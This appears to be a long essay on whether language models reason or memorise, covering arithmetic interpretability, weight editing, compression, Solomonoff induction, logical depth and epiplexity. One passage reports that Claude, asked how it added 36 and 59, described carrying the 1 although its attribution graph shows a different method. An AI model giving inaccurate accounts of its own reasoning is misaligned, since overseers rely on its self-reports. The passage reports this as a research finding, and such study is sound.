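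I don't think the helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts conflict as much as their papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to the helix's period-10 component will be most active for sums with a particular last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would list it as a remainder rule. A neuron that responds to the linear or period-100 component will look like a rule about a range. They regard such periodic features as only part of the mechanism, but some of their rules may well describe how individual neurons respond to a helix.

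### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Patching works best when the researcher already has some idea of what to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a more open-ended method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps between one prompt and its answer.

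1. They train a more readable set of components to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each component, called a feature, tends to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6.
2. They run a prompt and note which features are active, adding a correction for whatever the imitation gets wrong.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and to the answer, and draw the largest contributions as arrows.
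4. They group related features by hand, which gives them a hypothesis about how the model got its answer.
5. They test the hypothesis by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

When Claude added 36 and 59, the graph had two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits. It included a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Claude answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

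This method works without carrying the 1. It gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. A worse estimate would make the answer wrong by a multiple of ten, and a tester could look for such errors in the model's answers without examining its internals.

Lindsey's team then asked Claude how it got the answer. Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, but nothing in the graph corresponds to that. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about this research, Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing sums in one step. Claude gave its explanation after answering, so this doesn't show what happens when a model writes out the columns first and can use what it has written.

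### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the same study, Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It may have stored the link between Dallas and Austin directly, since the two often appear together. Or it may have recalled that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but Claude's answer changed to Sacramento.

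A single stored association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that. Claude must have combined the concept of a state with the request for a capital, in a step that also gives the correct answer for a different state. Both facts came from memory, but Claude reached the answer through an intermediate result, as the definition of reasoning requires. The graph also contained a weaker, direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so both the shortcut and the two-step route contributed to the answer.

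These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only a fraction of the computation. The remaining prompts may involve the same kinds of steps in a more tangled form, or something quite different, so we can't use the published graphs to estimate how often Claude reasons in steps.

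### Removing the weights used for recitation

All these methods start with one task and look for the parts of the model responsible for it. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead tried to sort a model's weights by whether many inputs share them.

Merullo's team used the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Influence functions also use this quantity. Weights that help with almost every input have fairly high curvature on almost every input, whereas weights that store one passage have very high curvature on that passage and hardly any on the rest, so their average over a large body of text is low. The team split the weight matrices into components, ranked the components by average curvature, and removed the lowest-ranked ones from three layers of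 OLMo-2 7B.

They first tried the idea on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Before the edit, the network gave the wrong, memorised label for 81.6% of those pictures and the true one for 10.5%. Afterwards the figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. Evidently the network could already recognise most of these pictures, but the memorised labels were overriding that ability.

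The language model lost some abilities and kept others.

| Task | Share of original performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

Rare facts suffered most. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while the most common kinds of facts hardly changed.

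Surprisingly, arithmetic behaves more like recall than like logic. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston 80 and Toulouse 160. The edited model set up the sum correctly, writing exactly the same steps as the original down to "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

This could mean that the original model had memorised many of its sums, which would be easy with numbers this small. It could also mean that addition relies on a precise mechanism that the model doesn't need for most text. A helix would fit this second explanation, because weights that matter only for numbers have low average curvature over ordinary text, even if their method is general. Merullo and colleagues mention both explanations and say they can only speculate. Weights with low curvature therefore have a narrow use, but they don't necessarily store particular sums.

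The table may also overstate the resilience of logic, because it gives shares of the original score. On a yes-or-no test, a model that originally scored 60% could lose the skill entirely and still keep 83% of its score by guessing. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. But the gap between logic and recitation is far too large for these problems to explain.

### When a set of rules becomes a procedure

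Researchers haven't agreed on when a collection of heuristics becomes a procedure, and counting the heuristics doesn't settle it. Nikankin and colleagues traced addition to about 3,200 neurons. About 500,000 pairs of whole numbers have a sum of 1,000 or less, so 3,200 is far too few for one neuron per sum, but it is far more parts than an adding machine with five dials has.

Levesque's Book B is a procedure because it reuses a table of single-digit sums for every column and passes on the carries. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 corresponds to one entry in that table. Since a procedure can also rely on memorised sums, asking whether a model has memorised anything doesn't show whether it follows a procedure.

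Reuse is therefore a better criterion than the number of rules, and ten-digit sums would be a good place to look for it. A model that reads numbers in groups of three digits would receive our running example as 4|736|205|918 plus 2|895|471|366. It has to write the 7 first, but 4 plus 2 is only 6, so it must already have worked out that 736 plus 895 is more than 1,000. An estimate of the answer's size and an exact last digit are not enough to produce the groups in between.

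None of the studies of large models described here traced a sum that long. If researchers found one circuit that detects a carry between any two neighbouring groups, and suppressing it disrupted carrying at every position but affected nothing else, it would be hard to deny that the model had a procedure for adding. If they instead found a separate rule for each position, and these rules failed on unusual combinations, Kambhampati's description would fit better, however many sums the model got right.

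## Measuring what is learned as compression

A single circuit that detects the carry at every position takes fewer bits to describe than a separate rule for each position, and both take fewer than a list of sums. Description length therefore gives a common scale for rules, shortcuts and lists. Researchers can measure part of this length without looking inside the network, because a language model's loss on a text is also the length of that text when compressed with the model.

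### Why predicting text compresses it

A token given probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record, which equals its loss, so a token predicted at 0.25 takes 2 bits. Arithmetic coding comes very close to these lengths, even when they aren't whole numbers.

Suppose we want to send the first three digits of the sum 7,631,677,284 to someone who already has the two numbers being added and a copy of our model. The model is good at estimating the size of a total but can't add exactly. We divide the range from 0 to 1 among the ten possible digits, in numerical order, giving each a share equal to the probability the model assigns it. We keep only the correct digit's share, divide it in the same way for the second digit, and repeat for the third.

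| Digit | Its probability | Probability of a smaller digit | Range that remains | Total cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5375 to 0.55 | 6.3 |

Every binary fraction that begins 0.1000101 lies in the final range, so we send the seven bits 1000101. The receiver runs the same model, finds that this number falls in the share for 7, divides that share as we did, and recovers the other digits in turn. We round to a whole number of bits only once per message, so even a book takes less than two bits more than the sum of its tokens' ideal code lengths.

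A model that can add, and gives each of the answer's ten correct digits a probability of 0.99, needs about 0.15 bits to encode the whole answer, compared with about 34 bits for a model that treats every possible total as equally likely.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, also showed the reverse conversion, from compressor to predictor. If adding a character makes a compressed file n bits longer, we can treat that character as having a probability proportional to 2^−n. The text they generated this way with gzip, a common file compressor, was gibberish.

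### The shortest possible description

In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, the length of its shortest program, is

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed computer or programming language that can run any program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that changing the language changes K(x) by no more than a constant, which depends on the two languages but not on x. For short strings, the choice of language can still largely determine K(x). For example, a program for adding takes about ten characters (80 bits) in a language with addition built in, and many more in one without it.

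Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The chance that a random string can be shortened by c bits or more is less than 2^−c, so fewer than one in a million random strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A large saving is therefore strong evidence of some regularity.

However, learning a rule saves only the bits that the rule can predict. In a line that adds two random ten-digit numbers, the two numbers take about 66 bits to encode and the sum, without the rule, takes about 34. Even a model that adds perfectly still has to encode the two numbers, so it shortens the line by only about a third.

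### Bits for the model and bits for the data

Since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, people compare particular models in practice. The principle of minimum description length is to prefer the model with the smallest total in a two-part code:

total length = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model

Suppose a rule for adding takes 1,000 bits to write down, and a list of worked sums takes 34 bits per sum. The rule is then shorter than the list from the 30th sum onward. The table also includes a hypothetical shortcut that takes 700 bits and leaves an average of 3 bits per answer to be corrected.

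| Number of sums | List | Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 340 | 730 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 1,700 | 850 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 6,800 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 34,000 | 3,700 | 1,000 |

The list is shortest for up to 22 sums, the shortcut from 23 to 99, and the rule beyond 100. A learner that always chose the shortest description would memorise at first, then use the shortcut, and learn to add only when it had enough examples to make the rule the shortest.

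Ordinary training minimises only the second part of the code, since the developers fix the number of parameters in advance. Prequential coding is another method, which avoids sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each example using the network's current prediction, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on it. The total code length is the length of the training program plus the loss on each example before the networks train on it, so memorising an example shortens the code only if the example appears again. Delétang and colleagues note that this method suits very large networks better, but it required too much computation for the models they tested.

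### A text model that compresses photographs

Delétang and colleagues used arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
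| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2, a stronger file compressor | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG for photographs, FLAC for speech | – | 58.5 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia, size counted | 17.7 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
| Chinchilla, size ignored | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, size counted | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech. It beats the specialised formats either way.)

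Chinchilla had trained almost entirely on text, so it is unlikely to have stored these photographs. The researchers turned each pixel into a text character and compressed every patch separately, so the model could adapt only to the earlier part of the same patch. Its compression improved as it saw more of a sequence. This is good evidence that a text model can pick up unfamiliar regularities from its context. The regularities may be very simple, though, since neighbouring pixels tend to be about equally bright.

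Counting the model's size reverses the result. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the compressed file and the program needed to read it are together 140 times the size of the original. Compared with LZMA2, Chinchilla saves about 0.15 gigabytes on each gigabyte of Wikipedia text, so it would need to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text to offset its own size.

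Later work shows that this penalty comes from Chinchilla's size rather than from neural networks in general. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) reports that small transformers trained on text, images and audio beat both general and specialised compressors, even when the transformers' own size counts toward the compressed size. *LUMI* (2026) points out that a text model isn't a complete image compressor, because it needs additional steps to convert pixels into tokens and its token probabilities back into pixel probabilities.

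### Compression and test scores

If better compression means that a model has learned more, it should also go with better answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 open models on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. To measure compression, they collected recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, which the models were unlikely to have trained on, and divided each model's total loss in bits by the number of characters. (Bits per token wouldn't be comparable, because models split text into tokens differently.)

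Average scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93. The relation was much weaker when the text didn't match the test, for example between scores on general knowledge and compression of computer code.

Three models from the first Qwen generation did better on mathematics than their compression predicted. They also assigned unusually high probabilities to the wording of questions from GSM8K and MATH, which suggests contamination. Huang and colleagues excluded these models when they fitted the line for mathematics, which is reasonable but makes the fit look tidier.

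The correlation doesn't show that compression causes the scores. Larger models with more training tend to do better at both.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the comparison on code with newer models and found no clear correlation in the original setting. This was partly a formatting problem. On one programming test, a checker found no code in 136 of StarCoder2-3B's responses. Brief training on how to present answers reduced that number to one. The researchers gave all their models this training, used a wider range of programming languages and tasks, and measured compression on code from repositories created between May and November 2024.

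A relation appeared again, but it was curved instead of straight. The logarithm of the score rose steadily as the number of bits per character fell (a correlation of −0.956), so each further bit saved added more points than the last. Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted, so the exact shape is less certain than the existence of a relation.

Both studies concern pretrained models from 2024 or earlier. Huang and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models because they no longer predict arbitrary text well. The measure also suits today's reasoning models poorly, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's answers without improving its predictions of web pages.

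### Is understanding compression?

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, argues that to comprehend something is to compress it. On his view, a scientific theory is a program that reproduces the observations, and it explains them only if the program is shorter than the observations. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended a related account in 2019. He holds, roughly, that one person understands a subject better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a more compact and accurate representation.

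These accounts fit addition well. A child who has learned the column method can produce any of 10^20 answers from a small rule, which is less to remember than a page of sums and covers far more cases.

An obvious objection to Chaitin's view is that gzip shrinks Wikipedia to a third of its size without understanding any of it. Chaitin can reply that finding repeated strings, which is all gzip does, is a poor kind of compression, and the gibberish gzip generated supports him. But the small transformer in the table compresses Wikipedia better than LZMA2, even counting the transformer's own size, and it would be odd to say that it understands an encyclopaedia. Wilkenfeld's version handles this better because it considers what useful information the compressed form can produce. However, much then depends on what "useful" means, which can't be settled by counting bits.

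Compression can also lose important information. Arithmetic coding with a model preserves the whole text, because the compressed file records whatever the model failed to predict. The model by itself has no such record, which is why Chiang compared it to a blurry copy. A rare error barely changes the model's loss, even if the error is serious. Suppose a text contains one ten-digit sum in every million tokens, and the other tokens take 2 bits each. Learning to add would save 34 bits out of about two million, or 0.0017%. A model could therefore compress the text very well without being able to add, which would make it useless for accounts.

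Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A program that adds by counting up one at a time could be shorter than one for column addition, but it would need nearly three billion steps for our running example. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from only the rules and its own games. The rules and training method have short descriptions, but the trained network is large, and it is hard to argue that training added nothing. Logical depth and epiplexity each try to account for running time.

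These objections do not refute the weaker claim that understanding usually involves compression. In the paper discussed next, Hector Zenil and colleagues add a condition that seems right. A theory replaces many facts with a shorter account, but its value comes from further consequences that a test could prove wrong.

### Do language models find the generating program?

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that no computer can fully implement. It considers every possible program and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n. It then reduces the weight of programs that predict the data badly and averages all the programs' predictions by weight.

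For addition, the ideal predictor would compare the 1,000-bit rule with a very short program that treats all totals as equally likely. After 29 sums, the short program has needed 986 bits to encode the totals, and it still has about 16,000 times the weight of the rule. After 30, it has needed 1,020 bits and the rule has about a million times its weight, so the predictor would switch from guessing to adding within a single example.

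Some researchers think language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Young and Witbrock (2024) offer this as a hypothesis in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, and *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) applies Solomonoff's framework to learning arithmetic. Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove it in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. They construct a program that outputs a text from a trained model and an arithmetic code for that text. Lowering the loss shortens the code, so the program gets more weight in Solomonoff's sum.

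Wan and Mei's proof establishes less than their paper's title suggests. They treat the trained weights as part of the computer, so the weights don't count towards the length of a program. By this measure, a network that had memorised the addition problems it was trained on would do as well as one that had learned to add. Their programs also contribute only part of Solomonoff's sum, and increasing that part doesn't show that it is close to the total.

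Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim take the opposite view in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). They observe that a model best lowers the loss by matching the probabilities in the training data, and that nothing in the loss favours short programs. A model can exploit repetition and frequent patterns without finding the process that generated the data, so good compression is only weak evidence that it has found that process.

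The first test used 48 binary sequences, each produced by a simple rule. Given the first 16 bits, a small transformer predicted the next 64 with 54% accuracy. A statistical compressor called CTW had a far lower next-bit loss but was no more accurate over the 64 bits. Methods that searched a list of 11,250 candidate rules reached up to 75%, but that list included the right rule, while the transformer had only the 16 bits to learn from. Giving every candidate equal weight worked better (75%) than weighting programs by length, as Solomonoff proposed (65%). Having the right rule among the candidates seems to have mattered more than favouring short ones.

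Their second test used 26 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. The models predicted streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the researchers compared them with a simple code that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A predictor that gives this code's predictions a 10% weight in its average can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind the code. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code on its worst stream, the median model was 36.5 bits behind, and the worst was 128 bits behind.

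The model that fell 128 bits behind used at least 5.3 bits per digit, when treating the three digits as equally likely would use only 1.6, so it was confidently wrong. This is decent evidence that the models aren't close to Solomonoff's ideal on such streams. But the researchers chose the 10% share, and in longer runs three models settled at about 7 to 13 bits behind, as a predictor that gave the simple code a smaller share would. Those three did worst on random digits, so their problem was finding patterns in noise rather than missing a program. Some of the paper's other measurements also changed when the researchers put spaces between the digits.

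Addition is a harder case for the claim that language models are only statistical compressors. A compressor that relies on repeated strings can't encode the answer to a new sum of two ten-digit numbers in much less than 34 bits, because the answer hardly ever repeats a string it has stored. To match the probabilities, a model must give the correct answer a probability near one for each of 10^20 questions. No model can store that many answers, so a close enough match on this task requires something compact that works like a rule.

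Training can find such a rule, as it did in the network that adds with five dials. But that network depended on weight decay, which penalises large weights and so acts a little like the first part of a two-part code. This supports the narrower argument that the loss alone doesn't favour short programs. Zenil and colleagues accept that networks can learn algorithms, and exempt the newest systems, such as Fable and Astra, which they say are no longer purely statistical.

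The overlapping heuristics found in large models fall between these cases. They capture much more than repetition, but nobody has shown that they amount to one compact program for sums of any length.

### Where the savings come from

Compressed size is a single total, so it doesn't show whether a model saved bits by learning a rule or by memorising text. Suppose a test file contains 100 new ten-digit sums and a famous speech of 1,700 tokens, and that a model that hasn't memorised the speech needs 2 bits per token to encode it. One model has learned to add but doesn't know the speech, and saves 3,400 bits on the sums. Another has memorised the speech but can't add, and saves 3,400 bits on the speech, so the two compressed files are the same length.

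Measuring the two parts separately would show the difference, provided the tester knows which items are new. Even on new sums, models that work differently can have the same average. If 3 bits remain per sum, the model may be slightly unsure of every answer, or it may add perfectly nine times out of ten and need 30 bits to correct the tenth. The second pattern would suggest a shortcut that fails on certain carries, which a tester could confirm by checking which sums need the most bits. The total measures how much regularity a model has captured, but not whether the model captured it as a rule, a set of shortcuts or a store of frequent passages.

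## Whether knowledge is accumulated computation

Compressed size also doesn't measure how long it takes to get from a short description to an answer. The axioms of arithmetic fit on one page and imply infinitely many theorems, but mathematicians can spend years proving a single one. When they succeed, they have observed nothing new, but they have learned a result they can reuse without repeating the work. Perhaps knowledge, or much of it, consists of the saved results of computation. If so, a model that remembers an answer and a model that works it out may differ mainly in when the computation was done.

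### Axioms and theorems

Formal theories of knowledge usually include rules such as "if you know P and you know Q, then you know that both are true". If such rules apply without limit, anyone who knows a few facts also knows everything that follows from them. Someone who had learned the rules of chess would know whether White can always force a win. Aaronson discusses this as the problem of logical omniscience, a name given by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka.

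We could avoid treating people as omniscient by defining a person's knowledge as a list of the sentences they know. But the list wouldn't explain how they know them, and Robert Stalnaker found a case where it is unclear what to include. People who remember some algebra can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, because the product is (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1,600 − 9. Few of them could name the prime factors of 1,591 as quickly. The same fact answers both questions, so it is hard to say whether that fact belongs on the list.

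Aaronson gives a similar example from the search for large primes. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has about 13 million digits. Nobody would say that we know the first prime after it, even though that description picks out exactly one number and we could write a program guaranteed to find it. Aaronson argues that this is because we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but no method that provably finds the second in a comparable time. On this view, whether we know something depends on how much computation we would still have to do.

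He therefore suggests treating knowledge as having an algorithm that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Someone can have a fast method for multiplying without one for factorising, which explains Stalnaker's case. Simple rules can also produce this kind of knowledge without leading to omniscience. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some basic operations, including addition and multiplication, and some ways of combining them. Together they generate exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

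The proposal has difficulties. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard if we treat it as a question about large numbers in general, but trivial for anyone who notices that the number ends in 0. Polynomial time also can't explain why nobody knows how to play perfect chess. On an ordinary board, perfect play takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10^60, and a fixed number counts as polynomial however large it is. Aaronson says complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of omniscience. Still, his account describes what a trained model knows better than a list of sentences does. The rules of addition and a model that can add both determine the same 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers, but only the model can produce any of them quickly.

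### Objects that take a long time to make

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett proposes measuring the work that has gone into an object by its logical depth, which he describes as the plausible number of computational steps in the object's history. A fossil is deep because it is hard to explain except as the product of a long evolution.

To make this exact, he imagines a monkey typing random programs into a standard computer. Let P(x) be the probability that the monkey's program outputs the string x and stops, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

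P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^−b

The monkey is more likely to type a short program than a long one, so short programs count for more. Suppose t is a billion steps and b is 20. If x is that deep, runs of a billion steps or fewer account for less than a millionth of the probability that the monkey produces x. The parameter b is necessary because there is always some chance that the monkey types a program containing x in full, which takes hardly any time to run.

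A random string has the longest possible description but is shallow, because printing it out is fast and no other program for it is much shorter. A long row of zeros is shallow too, because a short program prints it quickly. The second million digits of π may be deep. They look random, but a short program can compute them slowly. No short program is known that computes them quickly, though nobody has proved that none exists.

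Bennett also states a slow-growth law, under which a deep object can't be made quickly from a shallow one. A bottle of sterile nutrients will not suddenly fill with bacteria, but it soon will if we add a single bacterium, because most of the full bottle's depth was already present in that cell. By the same law, an object that lets us produce many deep objects quickly must itself be deep, because it has to contain the work they would otherwise require. We might call such an object wise. A mathematician's collection of lemmas is one example, and a trained model may be another.

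Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computation, but this doesn't prove that the weights are deep. Bennett's counterexample is an old rock, whose isotopes record the millions of years since it solidified. If a computer could simulate that ageing quickly, the rock would be shallow, because little happened to it in that time. Similarly, the network that adds with five dials needed thousands of passes through its training data, but anyone who knows its method could write down an equivalent network from a few cosines. A large language model may have no such shortcut, but this would be very difficult to prove, since a short, fast program that produces the weights could exist without anyone having found it.

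### Searching now or having searched before

Researchers in machine learning make a related distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser searches for an answer when it meets a problem, as a chess program does when it examines thousands of lines of play before choosing a move. An amortised optimiser has learned from a collection of solved problems to go straight from a problem to a solution. If R(x, y) scores the answer y to problem x, the two methods are

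direct: answer = the y that maximises R(x, y)

amortised: answer = f(x), where training has fitted f to many pairs of problems and good answers

The second method spreads the computation used in training over every later problem. Suppose a search takes 10,000 steps per problem, a learned answer takes 10, and training takes 10 million. After about 1,000 problems, the learned method will have taken fewer steps than search, even counting training.

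Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, used a trained network to identify promising moves and evaluate positions, then searched among those moves. A reasoning model does something similar when it draws on its weights for possible next steps and tries several in its chain of thought.

Reinforcement learning stores the results of search in a model's weights. The model described earlier, which solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, needs an average of 50 attempts to produce an answer that a checker accepts. If training raises its success rate to 90%, it needs 1.1. The search that the user would otherwise have had to run has taken place in training, which is what Kambhampati and colleagues meant by compiling the checker's signal into the weights. The disadvantage is that an amortised answer depends on the new problem resembling the old ones, whereas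 a search can continue on an unfamiliar problem for as long as computing power is available.

### Is a times table memorised?

A child who answers "56" to 7 × 8 without pausing has memorised the answer, in the ordinary sense of the word. But somebody once worked out that product, perhaps by adding seven eights, and the child now gets the result without doing the additions. The answer is both memorised and computed in advance, since "memorised" describes how the child produces it now, not where it came from.

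A child who knows the multiplication table may not have computed it. One child might work out the table and remember it, while another copies it from a poster. Both tables contain the same entries, and a test of speed and accuracy would not distinguish them. If the entry for 7 × 8 were missing or misprinted, the first child could work it out by adding 7 to 7 × 7. A language model is more often like the second child, because its training text is full of results that people worked out over centuries.

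How the child uses the multiplication table matters more. Its 100 entries, together with long multiplication, are enough to work out all 10^20 products of two ten-digit numbers. A list of 100 of those products would take up more room and be nearly useless.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, compare stored skills with the instructions built into a computer chip. A few simple instructions are enough to compute anything. Some chips also have special instructions that carry out a common sequence of steps at once, which saves time but uses more of the chip's area. Similarly, a mathematician who often needs the same argument turns it into a lemma. Achille and Soatto expect models to acquire more such shortcuts, and they deny that this is mere memorisation, because the models store a compressed procedure rather than a rote pattern. That is right for a built-in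 routine that accepts any input, but less convincing for 7 × 8 = 56, which answers one question and helps with others only when a procedure uses it.

### How much time experience can save

The same paper tries to quantify how much time past experience can save. It considers tasks with a checker, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests or proving a theorem in a formal language. A solver with no knowledge can eventually succeed at such a task by trying every possible answer until the checker accepts one, but it needs a faster method to succeed in a reasonable time.

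Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed that a single universal solver can handle every such task almost as well as a specialist, apart from a constant factor. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving a program of n bits a 2^−n share of the time, and checks whatever they produce. If A is the best solver for a task, ℓ(A) is the length of its program in bits, and T_A is the time it takes, then the universal solver's time satisfies

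T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A

Suppose the best program for a task is 40 bits long and takes one second to run. The universal solver may need 2^40 seconds, or about 35,000 years, to find it. If training has given the solver a stock of named subroutines that let it write the same program in 20 bits, the limit falls by a factor of about a million, to 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days. A hint that saved another 10 bits would lower the limit to about 17 minutes.

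Achille and Soatto extend this to language models, which produce chains of thought at random rather than running through a list of programs. They divide a chain's length by the probability that the model writes it, and call the result proper time. If a successful chain of 1,000 tokens has one chance in 512, its proper time is 512,000 tokens. Dividing by the probability prevents a lucky guess from looking like a fast method.

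Their main theorem compares the cost of the same chain h before and after the model has learned from data D:

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D)

ℓ(h) is the number of bits the model needs to encode the chain before training, and ℓ(h | D) is the number it needs after training on the data D. The difference is the information shared by the data and the chain, as measured by that model. If training raises the probability of our chain from 1/512 to 1/2, it shortens the encoding by 8 bits and makes the search 256 times faster.

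Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the theorem follows easily from their definition of proper time, so the definition is the more interesting part. The theorem holds the chain fixed, so it leaves out the time a model saves by finding a shorter chain. But it does connect compression with speed. A solver that knew nothing about addition but could check answers could find the sum of two ten-digit numbers by trying up to 20 billion totals. Knowing how to add removes that search, which is equivalent to about 34 bits, the same number that a compressor saves by predicting the sum.

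A further theorem limits the gain in bits to the length of the shortest program for the process that generates the tasks. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most when that process is complex, contrary to the usual preference for simple explanations. The conclusion is correct in the limit, but a process that takes only 40 bits to describe could still permit a trillion-fold speed-up.

They also cite evidence that human language doesn't run into such a limit. Under Hilberg's law, the information that one passage of n tokens gives about the next n grows in proportion to n^β, with β about 0.8 for natural language, so doubling the length of both passages would raise the shared information by about 74%. From this they estimate that a model needs roughly 100,000 training tokens to prepare for solutions of 10,000 tokens. They admit that this estimate is far too low for a model trained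 from scratch, partly because it assumes that the learner recognises and stores every useful fact the first time it appears.

### Solvers that search without learning

If experience only saves time, a solver with unlimited time has no reason to learn. Achille and Soatto call such a solver a savant. It could play perfect chess by examining every line of play to the end, without having studied a game.

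In our example, a solver that must finish in one second needs to have learned 40 bits about the solution. It needs 20 bits if it can take 12 days, and none if it can take 35,000 years. Achille and Soatto warn that developers who make models larger and give them more time to think could therefore see scores rise while the models learn less from their data. They recommend a reward that falls as the solver takes longer.

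Their argument shows that such a system could succeed without learning, but not that training would produce one. Real computing budgets are tiny compared with the number of possible answers to a hard problem. A savant adding ten-digit numbers has about 20 billion totals to try, which is just about practical on a modern computer, but with thirty-digit numbers it would have more than 10^30. A more realistic concern is that two systems with the same score may have learned different amounts, with the one that learned less making up the difference by searching. Developers who publish a score should therefore also publish the computing time, including time spent on attempts that the checker rejected.

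### Structure that a limited observer can learn

The game-playing system AlphaZero, with its short recipe and large trained network, presents a puzzle for the usual measures of information. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + a constant

where K is the length of the shortest description. AlphaZero's weights must therefore have a short description too, namely "run this training method on the rules of chess". Yet they contain ideas about openings and the value of pieces that nobody put there.

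Finzi and colleagues blame the assumption that the observer has unlimited time. The short description is useless to anyone who can't afford thousands of hours on specialised chips. They therefore allow only programs that finish within a time limit T, and choose the program P* that minimises

length of P + expected number of bits to encode the data X using P

This is the two-part code of minimum description length with a time limit. Epiplexity, S_T(X), is the length of P* and measures the structure that an observer can extract within that limit. Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the number of bits still needed to encode the data given P*, and measures what looks random to that observer.

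The hypothetical adding programs compared earlier illustrate the definition. The rule took 1,000 bits and made no errors. The shortcut took 700 bits and needed another 3 bits per sum to correct its errors. A program with no information about addition needed 34 bits per sum.

| Number of sums | Does the observer have time to run the rule? | Best program | S_T, in bits | H_T, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
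| 20 | Yes | The one that knows nothing | Near 0 | 680 |
| 1,000 | No | The shortcut | 700 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | Yes | The rule | 1,000 | 0 |

The answer depends on both the data and the observer. With only twenty sums, describing the rule for addition takes more space than the rule saves. An observer without enough computing time to carry digits has to treat part of each sum as noise.

A program can create a great deal of apparent randomness without creating anything worth learning, and pseudorandom numbers are the clearest case. A secure generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can reliably tell from coin tosses. If a 128-bit seed produces a million bits, the shortest description of the output is the seed plus the generator, but an observer without the seed can't find that description in a reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues prove that for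 such an observer the output has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has shown.

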